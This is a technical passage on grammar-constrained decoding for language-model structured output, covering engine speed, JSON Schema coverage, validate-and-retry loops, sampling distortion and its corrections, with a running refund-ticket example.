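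The harder problem is that the model's tokens don't match the grammar's symbols. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) uses a small arithmetic grammar of whole numbers, plus signs and brackets, with a vocabulary that includes the tokens `+1` and `1(`. After `(12`, the token `+1` is valid because it adds a plus sign and starts another number. The token `1(` is invalid because, although the 1 could extend 12 to 121, an opening bracket can't follow a number. The engine has to split the token at the symbol boundary and check each piece with the parser. JSON has the same problem with tokens such as a space joined to a quotation mark.

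A crude engine can avoid this work by permitting only tokens that match a single grammar symbol. The output is still valid, but the model has to build it from tokens it would rarely choose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that this cut Mistral 7B's accuracy on school math problems answered in JSON from 41.5% to 30.8%. The model scored 41.8% with an engine that properly handles tokens spanning more than one symbol.

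### Precomputing the permitted tokens

A naive engine tests every token in the vocabulary at every step, which takes about 128,000 parser calls per generated token for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes three common shortcuts. If a token fails, every longer token that begins with it also fails, so the engine can skip those. Tokens that correspond to the same sequence of grammar symbols can share one parser call. For each parser state, the engine can also check in advance any token whose validity doesn't depend on the rest of the stack.

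Tokens whose validity depends on the stack keep engines slow. After `((x`, the engine can allow `)` or `))` but not `)))`, because only two brackets are open. To check this, it has to look several entries down the stack, which earlier engines do by running the parser again for each such token.

Li, Dong and colleagues propose Parser Stack Classification (PSC), which does this work before the model starts writing. They prove that the parser situations that permit a given token form a regular language, so a finite-state machine can recognize them by reading the stack as a string. For the token `))`, the machine checks that the top two entries are open brackets. PSC builds a machine for every token, merges them, and stores a list of permitted tokens for each state in which the merged machine can stop. If the longest bracket token is `)))`, the only four cases after the x are no open brackets,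 one, two, or at least three. Before each token, the engine reads the stack once and looks up the list, so the time this takes doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

The table gives the average time to find the permitted tokens, in microseconds per step on a single processor thread.

| Engine | JSON, Llama 3 | JSON, Gemma 3 | Java, Llama 3 | Java, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatron | failed | failed | 393,540 | 696,145 |
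| XGrammar | 26,258 | 54,164 | 309,514 | 649,321 |
| GreatGramma | 8,556 | 25,717 | 21,403 | 43,219 |
| LLGuidance | 73 | 72 | 1,352 | 1,803 |
| PSC | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

PSC is about 30 times faster than LLGuidance, the fastest of the older engines, on JSON and more than 500 times faster on Java. For a single JSON request, the difference would be hardly noticeable. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured about 15 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B with no constraint, and LLGuidance's 73 microseconds would add half a percent. The gain matters more on a busy server, where one thread serving 256 requests in turn would need about 19 milliseconds per step with LLGuidance and 0.6 with PSC. This fits Li, Dong and colleagues' finding that, over whole outputs, PSC's lead grew with the number of simultaneous requests and shrank with a larger model.

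The preparation took about 28 seconds per JSON schema for Llama 3, and 78 minutes and 255 GiB of memory for the database language SQL. With a JSON schema and a one-billion-parameter model, PSC saves enough time over LLGuidance to make up for the preparation after about 25 seconds of writing. A refund desk that uses one schema for thousands of tickets would soon make up that time, but a service that receives a new schema with every request would not. PSC also handles only deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to pursue two readings at once, though these include most programming languages and JSON schemas.

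Ordinary engines also take less time to run than they used to. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) predicted that a JSON constraint would at least halve the speed of the serving program vLLM. In tests with two 8-billion-parameter models, the constraint slowed it by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, because the engine now finds the permitted tokens while the model is computing its probabilities. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes an engine that finds the permitted tokens on the graphics processor without a precomputed table, but it was tested on only one machine, one model family and ten schemas.

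A constraint can speed up generation. On function-call schemas, Geng, Cooper and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per token with the engine Guidance and 15.4 with no constraint. Guidance was faster because it fills in forced text, such as field names, without running the model. Two other engines, llama.cpp and Outlines, took about 30 milliseconds per token, and Outlines took another 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

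On commercial services, the compilation delays the first request. At launch, OpenAI said the delay was under 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. According to its documentation, Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Changing the schema's structure triggers a new compilation, but rewording a field's description doesn't.

### Uneven support for JSON Schema

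A fast engine is of little use if it can't handle the schema. JSONSchemaBench contains 9,558 real schemas from sources such as public code repositories and function definitions. Geng, Cooper and colleagues ran six engines on most of them and measured declared and empirical coverage. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error, and empirical coverage is the share for which it then produces a valid output. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it shows how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

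| Engine | Coverage: function calls | Coverage: GitHub, 10–30 fields | Coverage: GitHub, 100–500 fields | Compliance: GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | not reported | not reported |
| No constraint | 90% | 65% | 13% | 13% |

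*Coverage is empirical coverage. Geng and colleagues left out Gemini's results on the largest schemas because it accepted fewer than 1% of them.*

The open engines and the commercial ones failed in opposite ways. OpenAI rejected most of the larger schemas but kept its promise on nearly all of those it accepted. The open engines accepted more and then often failed to deliver. (Part of this comes from the test's time limits of 40 seconds for compiling and 40 for writing, which account for most of Outlines' failures. The open engines also had to work with a tiny model, Llama 3.2 1B, so the table doesn't rank them fairly against OpenAI.)

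Geng, Cooper and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of examples. An engine should allow every valid example and block every invalid one. XGrammar had compile errors in only 3 categories, but it let through at least one invalid example in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 categories and let through an invalid example in only one. XGrammar's pattern is worse for anyone auditing a system, because a compile error appears on the first day, while a rule that the engine silently ignores appears only when a bad value gets through. The benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's repository, so its makers are not neutral, although they publish everything needed to repeat the test.

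These results date from early 2025, and the products have changed. XGrammar now uses a different type of parser. In August 2026, Li, Dong and colleagues found that XGrammar and LLGuidance handled at least 99.9% of their JSON examples correctly. However, they had first discarded every schema that their own parser couldn't process, so their result provides little evidence about difficult schemas.

In *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested newer models from the commercial services on the same collection. On the GitHub schemas with 10 to 30 fields, OpenAI's structured output succeeded 73.9% of the time with GPT-5 nano, compared with 29% in the earlier test, and Google's succeeded 89.0% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 7%. On those with 100 to 500 fields, OpenAI's succeeded 33.4% of the time and Google's 44.5%. The two studies may have prepared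 the schemas differently, but increases this large suggest that the providers now support much more of the standard.

OpenAI and Anthropic still don't support all of JSON Schema, and they support different parts of it. OpenAI's current guide lists text patterns, number ranges and list lengths as supported. It allows up to 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 `enum` values, and returns an error for a schema outside the supported subset. Anthropic's service, generally available since February 2026, doesn't support limits on numbers or string length, according to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*. If the refund desk adds `"minimum": 0` to `days_since_purchase`, OpenAI's decoder should block a minus sign, but Anthropic's won't.

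Client libraries handle the unsupported rule differently. Anthropic's Python and TypeScript libraries move it from the schema into the field's description, where the model can read it but the decoder doesn't enforce it. They then validate the reply against the developer's original definition. Anthropic's Java library instead rejects the schema before sending it. A developer can't tell from a successful request which rules the decoder is enforcing.

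### Limits of the guarantee

Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that constrained decoding produces an allowed string whenever the output reaches its end marker. This holds because every sampled token leaves text that can still be completed into an allowed string, and the engine permits the end marker only when the text is complete. The guarantee doesn't cover outputs that hit their length limit before reaching the end marker.

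Blocking can't by itself force the model to finish, either. JSON permits spaces and line breaks between its symbols, so another space is almost always a legal token. OpenAI warns that in its older JSON mode, which enforces JSON but no particular schema, a model may write blank space until it reaches the limit if the prompt never mentions JSON. *Breaking the Space Barrier* describes an engine whose outputs always parse, even at the limit. That would prevent a crash, but the last text field could still end mid-sentence. On the commercial services, the refund program should check for a truncated reply or a refusal before it reads the answer.

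Conditions that link several fields are a further gap. Some conditions on the refund answer are easy to enforce during writing and others are impossible:

| Condition | What can enforce it |
|---|---|
| `decision` is one of three values | The decoder |
| `days_since_purchase` is not negative | The decoder on OpenAI's service; a validator after the reply on Anthropic's |
| `opened_quote` is null whenever `opened` is null | A schema with two permitted shapes, if the engine supports one; otherwise a validator |
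| `opened_quote` appears word for word in the ticket | A program that has the ticket |

A developer could enforce the third condition by putting the two fields in a nested object and using `anyOf`, JSON Schema's keyword for alternatives, to allow either two nulls or a true/false value with a quotation. The nesting is necessary because OpenAI supports `anyOf` inside a schema but not at its top level.

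Lee and colleagues attribute part of this gap to JSON Schema's ability to express conditions that no context-free grammar can. That is true of some conditions, but their list includes minimum and maximum values, which OpenAI now supports and which a long enough regular expression can describe. Some conditions are beyond JSON Schema as well. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, required a count field to equal the length of a list and a main entity to appear among the entities listed. JSON Schema can't express either condition, so both have to be checked on the finished reply. In Verma's tests, every reply that reached these checks passed them, so current models may rarely get such simple links wrong. Separate rule checks are needed to determine whether an approved refund follows the shop's policy.

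### Validating the reply and asking again

The alternative leaves the model free to write anything. The developer puts the schema in the prompt, and a validator compares the finished reply with it. Verma used Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against a declared structure. If the check fails, the program sends the error back and the model tries again:

```
messages = instructions, schema and ticket
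repeat up to 4 times:
    reply  = model(messages)
    errors = validate(reply)
    if there are no errors: return reply
    add the reply and the errors to messages
return failure
```

If the model answers `"decision": "unclear"`, the error message can name the field and list the three permitted values. The model can then choose "insufficient evidence", whereas blocking invalid tokens might have led it straight to "approve". Validation guarantees only that the program never accepts an invalid reply. The program may still run out of attempts without getting a valid one.

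Lee and colleagues compared this loop with the providers' structured output on all 9,558 schemas, allowing up to five retries.

| Model | Structured output | First free reply | After retries with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% (1.7 seconds) | 86% | 94% (3.6 seconds) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% (1.9 seconds) | 91% | 98% (3.1 seconds) |

*Share of schemas with a valid output, with the time taken in parentheses.*

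The loop scores much higher than structured output, but most of its lead comes before any retry. GPT-5 nano's first unconstrained reply was valid for 86% of the schemas, about 36 points more than with structured output, probably because an unconstrained reply doesn't depend on an engine accepting the schema. This matters a lot to a company that has to work with other people's schemas, but much less to the refund desk, which can write its own schema within the supported subset. On the function-call schemas, which are mostly simple, GPT-5 nano scored 97.0% with structured output and 98.8% with the loop.

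The error message itself adds little on simple schemas. Lee and colleagues also tried discarding each invalid reply and starting again without feedback, which reached 94% for GPT-5 nano and 97% for Gemini. Feedback made a clear difference only on large schemas. On those with more than 500 fields, it raised GPT-5 nano's result from 86.6% to 92.1% and Gemini's from 87.2% to 93.3%, presumably because a fresh attempt at such a schema is likely to contain a new mistake. Validating typically adds one to three seconds per schema.

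### How unconstrained replies fail

Verma examined the failures themselves. In August 2026, nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions about general knowledge and company finances in three stages, each with its own schema. They listed the entities in the question, gathered facts about them and wrote an answer. Each stage allowed three retries. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed validation, in seven ways:

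| Main fault | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| JSON wrapped in a code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier that doesn't match the required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| A copy of the schema instead of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside a closed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other JSON that doesn't parse | 1 | 0.1% |

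The prompt told the models not to write a code fence, which is a pair of lines with three backticks that chat programs use to display code. Claude Haiku 4.5 still wrote one in all 475 of its first attempts.

Haiku accounts for 878 of the 1,126 failures, so the overall failure rate of 28.2% reflects that model more than the method. Without Haiku, the rate was 9.3%. Haiku failed in 66.1% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 in 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 4.9%, and the three GPT-5.6 models in 3.5% to 5.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same failure rate but failed differently. GPT-4o mostly returned the schema, while Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote too much. Newer models can also have faults that older ones lacked. Sonnet 5 used a code fence in most of its failures, while Sonnet 4.6 never did.

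A program can delete a fence, but when Verma did this, only 327 of the 681 fenced replies (48.0%) passed. The other 354 had a second fault, nearly always text over its length limit. Two models used fences, and deleting them fixed 90.2% of Sonnet 5's fenced replies and 45.3% of Haiku's.

The hidden faults also wasted retries. The validator stopped at the fence, so it reported a JSON parsing error but not the excess length. After one such error message, 240 of Haiku's 475 second attempts passed. By the third attempt the fences were gone, and every failure from then on was due to length. In all 24 cases where Haiku used up its attempts, the field that was too long in the last reply had also been too long in the first. In 23 of them, Haiku had received only one error about that field's length before its last attempt.

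Verma suggests removing the fence before validating, so that the first error message describes the real fault. Verma didn't test this, but it is very easy to try, and based on the logs, it would have made about a third of retry messages (354 of 1,101) more informative.

Sometimes replies fail validation because the schema is too strict. Sonnet 4.6 failed 18 times because its text was too long, usually by a small margin, such as 251 to 315 characters in a field limited to 250. When Verma revalidated the same replies with higher limits, all 18 passed, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. A decoder that enforces the limit would also have made these replies valid, but it would have done so by allowing only a closing quotation mark after the 250th character, even in the middle of a word. Unless something downstream needs the limit, it is better to measure how long the answers are and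 raise the limit accordingly.

The loop eventually worked in most cases. Of 973 runs, 948 completed all three stages, and seven of the nine models completed every run. Haiku completed 142 of 166, and its completed runs averaged 9.4 attempts, compared with three for a run without failures. Each retry included the error message, so the study can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of trying again. Verma also wrote the schemas, and checked only whether the replies were valid, not whether they were correct.

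### Blocking, retrying, or both

Verma didn't test constrained decoding, but how it works shows which failures it would prevent. The reply has to begin with a brace, so it can't begin with a code fence or a sentence of prose. Where the engine supports `enum` and patterns, constrained decoding also rules out unlisted values and malformed identifiers. Anthropic's service doesn't enforce string lengths, however, so Haiku, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 would still need a validator. Text over the limit was Haiku's last remaining fault and the most common fault of the other two.

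Blocking helps small models most, since they make more formatting mistakes. Li, Dong and colleagues found that enforcing the schema raised the share of exactly correct JSON answers from 28.3% to 56.6% for Gemma 3 270M and from 55.6% to 68.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, even though they had removed code fences from the unconstrained answers. Blocking also gives a result in a single pass, which suits programs that can't wait for several attempts. Lee and colleagues add that it may keep an advantage for unfamiliar formats, such as a company's private query language, because models have seen far less of these in training than they have of JSON.

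Validation works with any model, including one whose provider offers no structured output, and it can check anything a program can compute. It also applies a schema the same way across providers, whereas two decoders given the same schema may enforce it to different degrees. However, validation can require extra attempts and may still end without a valid output. Retries can also do harm when the schema is unreasonable, as with the minimum counts that made models pad their lists.

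Most developers should combine token blocking with validation and retries. According to Anthropic's current documentation, structured outputs need no retries for schema violations, but the company's own Python library still validates each reply after generation. For the refund desk, the decoder can enforce the field names, the types and the three decisions. A validator then checks the links between fields and the full schema, including any rules the decoder doesn't support. If validation fails, the program can retry once or twice with an error message that identifies the specific fault. A truncated reply needs a higher length limit rather than an error message, and a refusal shouldn't trigger a retry at all. If the last attempt also fails, the desk should hold the ticket, even if an earlier reply could be patched into a valid object.

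## How blocking tokens shifts the model's choices

In the refund example, blocking the token `unclear` raised the probability of `approve` from 0.40 to 0.625. Some shift is unavoidable, because the probability of a forbidden answer has to move to the permitted ones. But an engine that blocks step by step doesn't account for how each permitted token is likely to continue, so it can often produce answers that the model would rarely write unconstrained.

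### Rescaling at every token or once at the end

Let $N(x)$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens after the text $x$. It was 0.64 in the refund example. The engine divides by this number at every step, so a complete allowed output $y=y_1\dots y_n$, counting the end marker as its last token, gets the probability

$$q(y)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{N(y_{<i})}=\frac{p(y)}{\prod_{i=1}^{n}N(y_{<i})}$$

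where $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. The ideal is the model's own distribution restricted to the set $L$ of allowed strings. It drops every other output and rescales once:

$$p(y\mid L)=\frac{p(y)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'\in L}p(y')$$

Here $Z$ is the probability that the model would produce an allowed output if it wrote freely. Dividing the first formula by the second gives the distortion:

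$$\frac{q(y)}{p(y\mid L)}=\frac{Z}{\prod_{i=1}^{n}N(y_{<i})}$$

$Z$ is the same for every output, but the product varies. If the engine blocks most of the probability at some step, the product is small and the output becomes too likely. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes this as amplifying low-probability outputs.

Suppose the model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A valid ending follows A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time.

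| First token | Model's probability | Probability of a valid ending | Both together | Blocking | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 60% | 14.3% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 40% | 85.7% |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid string, so the engine blocks neither. It picks A 60% of the time and then forces a valid ending. Without blocking, the model would produce a valid string starting with A with probability 0.06, and one starting with the other token with probability 0.36. The ideal distribution divides each of these by their sum, $Z=0.42$, so A should be picked about 14% of the time. Blocking instead divides A's 0.06 by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step, and these totals multiply to 0.1. This makes A 0.42/0.1 = 4.2 times too likely.

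Blocking a token doesn't distort the model's choices if it multiplies the probability of every allowed output by the same factor, because that factor cancels out. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to open with a code fence. Blocking the fence wouldn't by itself change which decision the model reaches, because every valid answer has to start with the same brace.

No answer's probability can differ between the two distributions by more than $1-Z$, because both give each allowed output at least its original probability $p(y)$ and so agree on at least $Z$ of the total. If a model would follow the schema 95% of the time on a given ticket without enforcement, blocking can move the chance of "approve" at most five percentage points from the ideal. In the example with A and B, the limit is 58 points and the actual shift is 46. A developer can estimate $Z$ by putting the schema in the prompt, switching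 enforcement off and measuring the share of replies that are valid.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

The standard diagnosis comes from Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, and about 90% of its unconstrained answers did end in 1. When they blocked tokens to enforce a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share fell to 30%. About half the constrained answers began with 0, and the grammar then forced the model to complete 00000, a string to which it assigns a tiny probability.

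To sample from the ideal distribution token by token, an engine would have to weight each candidate $v$ by its prospects:

$$p(v\mid x,L)\propto p(v\mid x)\,c(xv)$$

Park and colleagues call $c(xv)$ the expected future grammaticality, which is the probability that the model, writing freely after $xv$, would end up with an allowed string. In the example above, it is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Ordinary blocking in effect sets it to 1 for every permitted token. Computing it exactly is infeasible for realistic grammars because it requires summing the probabilities of all possible continuations.

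Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates $c$ from its own earlier outputs. It starts with every estimate at 1, which gives the same choices as blocking. After each output, it works back from the end, subtracting the probability of the tokens the grammar blocked along the way. Suppose the ending in the example is a single token. If the first output starts with A, the estimate for A falls to 0.1, and the chance of choosing A next time falls from 60% to 13%. If the first output starts with B, only the estimate for B falls, to 0.9, and the chance of choosing A rises to 62.5%, further from the ideal.

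ASAp's estimates eventually converge, but this can take a very long time. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral 7B, and on some problems the distribution had barely improved by the end. The effect on correctness also varied. On one string-editing problem, ASAp produced a correct program in 1,588 samples and blocking in 12. On another, ASAp was correct in 69 samples and blocking in 363, because blocking happened to favor the most likely outcome.

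### Sampling remedies

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the program discards invalid outputs. This is the validate-and-retry loop without the error message. It needs $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is 2.4 in the example, but $Z$ can be far smaller than it is there. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2 of 500 test scripts Llama 3.1 8B wrote for a database engine were valid. On the same task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the ideal distribution than samples from plain blocking.

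Their own method is a Markov chain, a process that repeatedly revises an output. It starts with an output written under blocking, cuts it at a random point and writes a new ending, also under blocking. It then decides whether to keep the new version. When the new version is written from scratch, the decision only compares the two versions' products of step-wise terms. A move from A to B is always accepted, and a move from B to A is accepted one time in nine. After enough rounds, A appears 14.3% of the time, but the method gives no way to tell how many rounds are enough.

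*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARS, a more efficient form of rejection sampling. Each time the model writes an output, CARS records every invalid token the model could have chosen at each step and rules out those continuations in later attempts. Unlike ASAp, it discards failed outputs instead of forcing a valid ending, so the accepted outputs follow the ideal distribution exactly, starting with the first.

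They compared the methods on 1,034 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had to translate into database queries:

| Method | Correct queries | Outputs drawn per question |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Markov chain | 56.9% | 10 |
| Adaptive weighted rejection | 56.7% | 10 |

So correcting the distortion improved the result by about five points here and took 11% more samples. CARS works less well when the model gives valid strings almost no probability. For one set of database test scripts, none of the exact methods obtained 100 valid outputs from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

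Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) brought sequential Monte Carlo to this problem in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. The method corrects the distortion while the model is still generating text. It extends several partial outputs in parallel, typically ten. After each token it multiplies each output's weight by $N(x)$, and from time to time it copies outputs with high weights and drops those with low weights. In the example, an output that starts with A soon has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for one that starts with B.

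The last row of the table shows this method combined with a sampler from *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025). The sampler needs far fewer grammar checks per token, and it runs faster with stronger models because they propose fewer forbidden tokens.

The weights can also include checks too slow to run on every candidate token. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the effect of such checks separately from the effect of correcting for blocking. On database queries, the correction raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.7%, and checking that each column belonged to the right table raised it to 58.1%. On chemical formulas for drug-like molecules, the correction raised the average quality score from 0.189 to 0.228, and a chemistry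 program that rejects impossible molecules raised it to 0.392. Overall, Loula and colleagues call the gains from the correction modest compared with those from the other components.

### A correction learned from the parser

All of these methods repeat their extra work for each request. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SHIM, a program that does most of this work once per grammar. SHIM estimates the same quantity $c$ with a small statistical model whose only inputs are the parser's place in the grammar, its place within the current word, and the candidate token. After `(bv`, for instance, the parser's place in the grammar reflects only the bracket, but the partial word already limits the next operator to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`.

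SHIM is trained on 1,000 outputs per grammar, which the language model writes without any constraint. Each token becomes one training example, labeled by whether the finished output parsed. The classifier is either a logistic regression or a small neural network. While the language model writes, SHIM multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the classifier's estimate of the chance that the finished output will parse, then rescales the results. Blocked tokens stay blocked, so the outputs stay valid.

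The main test used Mistral 7B with 14 grammars for formulas on four-bit numbers. KL divergence measures how far a method's distribution is from the ideal one, and it is 0 when the two match exactly.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
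| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic version was faster than plain blocking, probably because it avoids long forced endings. Preparing it requires the 1,000 outputs, which would take just under an hour to generate one at a time and less in batches, plus at most five minutes of fitting. Özgü and colleagues also tried four database queries. The logistic version came closer to the ideal than blocking on three of them but was farther from it on the fourth (0.375 against 0.251), the only one that combined tables. The logistic version took 4.8 seconds per output, compared with 3.9 for blocking and about 80 for ASAp.

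These results are promising, but the measure makes every method look better than it is. It covers only valid strings that the model itself wrote in 1,000 attempts, which leaves out very improbable strings like 00000, where blocking does the most harm. The study also doesn't report whether the outputs were correct. And since SHIM doesn't take the prompt into account, a refund desk using it would apply the same factor to `insufficient` on every ticket.

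### What a perfect correction leaves unchanged

*AdapTrack* (2025), another method of this kind, states the common goal as a ratio. For any two valid outputs $y$ and $y'$,

$$\frac{p(y\mid L)}{p(y'\mid L)}=\frac{p(y)}{p(y')}$$

If a model gives an unsupported "approve" six times the probability of "insufficient evidence", a sampler that perfectly preserves the model's relative probabilities among allowed outputs will still choose "approve" six times as often on average. Nor will it make a model use escape values, such as "insufficient evidence", if the model doesn't already use them.

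The correction can even make the answer worse. In the refund example from the previous section, the model gave `insufficient` a probability of 0.16, and ` evidence` a probability of 0.40 after it. If the rest of each permitted value follows with certainty, the whole calculation is:

| Decision | Model's probability | Blocking | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.400 | 62.5% | 73.5% |
| insufficient evidence | 0.064 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
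| deny | 0.080 | 12.5% | 14.7% |

With these invented numbers, blocking made the right answer too likely, and an exact correction cuts its probability by more than half. Mathematically, the distortion can favor either right or wrong answers.

The ideal distribution is also defined over strings, regardless of their meaning. Without constraints, this model would have written "unclear", "insufficient information" or "insufficient evidence" about 45% of the time, and "approve" 40% of the time. Only "insufficient evidence" is valid among the first three, so the probability of the other two is lost. Listing the permitted values in the prompt, or choosing an escape value that the model already tends to write, would probably help this desk more than a better sampler. An outside check like the chemistry program can also change the outcome, because it adds information that the model's probabilities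 lack.

### Training the model under the grammar

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, change the model instead of the sampler. Their method needs example inputs but no reference answers. For each input, the model writes three outputs under the grammar. Beam search, which keeps several probable partial outputs at each step, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output $y$ for the input $u$, without the grammar:

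$$r(u,y)=(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\log p_0(y\mid u)}{|y|\,s_1}+\lambda\,\frac{\log p_0(u\mid y)}{|u|\,s_2}$$

The direct term is higher when the output is likely given the input, and the reverse term is higher when the frozen model could reconstruct the input from the output. The lengths $|y|$ and $|u|$ are in tokens, $s_1$ and $s_2$ put the terms on a common scale, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. Training makes an output more likely if it scores above the average of the other three and less likely if it scores below, and it penalizes drift from the original model.

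The tests used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were translating English into sign-language glosses (written labels for signs), classifying scientific abstracts, and extracting names into JSON. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Model | Blocking | Blocking with beam search | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
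| Abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Training improved on plain blocking by an average of 9.8 points across the three model sizes. Each training run took roughly 5 to 18 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and a new grammar requires a new run. Once trained, the model writes each answer in a single pass, while beam search takes about three times as much computation and the sampling methods about ten times. Beam search on the untrained model still did better at extracting names, by seven points for the largest model.

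GrammarRL isn't designed to restore the original distribution, so the limit described above doesn't necessarily apply. The direct term alone doesn't avoid that limit, since it rewards outputs that were already likely under the original model. In one gloss translation, beam search replaced three content words with the generic gloss X. The result was almost as likely under the model as the reference translation but scored 11 out of 100. The reverse term gave it the lowest score of the four outputs compared, because a string of X's gives little information about the original sentence.

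Bayes' rule shows how far this can go. If the model's probabilities were consistent in both directions, then

$$\log p_0(u\mid y)=\log p_0(y\mid u)-\log p_0(y)+\log p_0(u)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given input. The reverse term therefore amounts to the direct one with a discount for answers that are common in general. (Real models aren't perfectly consistent, so it may pick up a little more than that.)

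Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 on the silent ticket and 0.7 on an average ticket, while it gives "insufficient evidence" 0.3 on the silent ticket and 0.1 on an average one. The reverse term then favors "insufficient evidence", which is three times as likely as usual, and training could make the model less likely to approve by default. But if the model misreads "in its original box" as proof that nobody opened the item, "approve" becomes more likely than usual, and both terms may reward the mistake. GrammarRL therefore overcomes the limit only partly, because it can correct a default answer but has no independent way to detect a misreading.

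The reverse term also carries a risk for systems that need to leave fields empty. In the name-extraction task, the untrained 1B model wrongly left 8.6% of the fields empty. Training on the direct term alone raised this to 23.7%, and training on the reverse term alone cut it to 2.1%. But the overall score peaked at 62.5 with a reverse weight of 0.25 and fell to 54.8 with the reverse term alone. Tuccio and colleagues suspect the model had started to fill fields that should have stayed empty, or to fill fields with the wrong text. With the 8B model, the reverse term alone lowered the score from 75.2 to 59.7.

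None of the three tasks had inputs where the right response was to decline for lack of evidence. Anyone who trains a refund model this way should count fields the model wrongly filled in separately from fields it wrongly left empty.

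## Letting the model reason before the format applies

The first field in the refund schema is `days_since_purchase`. For a purchase on 27 January and a return on 28 February, the right value is 32, two days too late for a refund. A person might count four days to the end of January and add 28. A model that has to start its reply with the JSON object can't write those steps down, because only an integer or null may follow the field's name. The model has to output a number before it has worked one out, so a better sampler wouldn't fix this.

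### How a format can lower accuracy

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and every step it writes becomes input for the next one. A format that requires the answer first removes those steps. *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) measures the effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, got 84.9% right when it wrote freely and 16.1% when a grammar made it begin with the answer.

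Even when a schema has room for reasoning, the model has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and the order of the fields while it solves the problem. The extra text also uses tokens, so the model may reach its length limit before it answers.

Enforcement can distort a model's choice among the permitted tokens, and it can also block the tokens the model would normally reason with. For example, many models put each step of a calculation on its own line, but a JSON string can't contain a raw line break. The model has to write a backslash and an "n" instead, which looks unlike most worked solutions.

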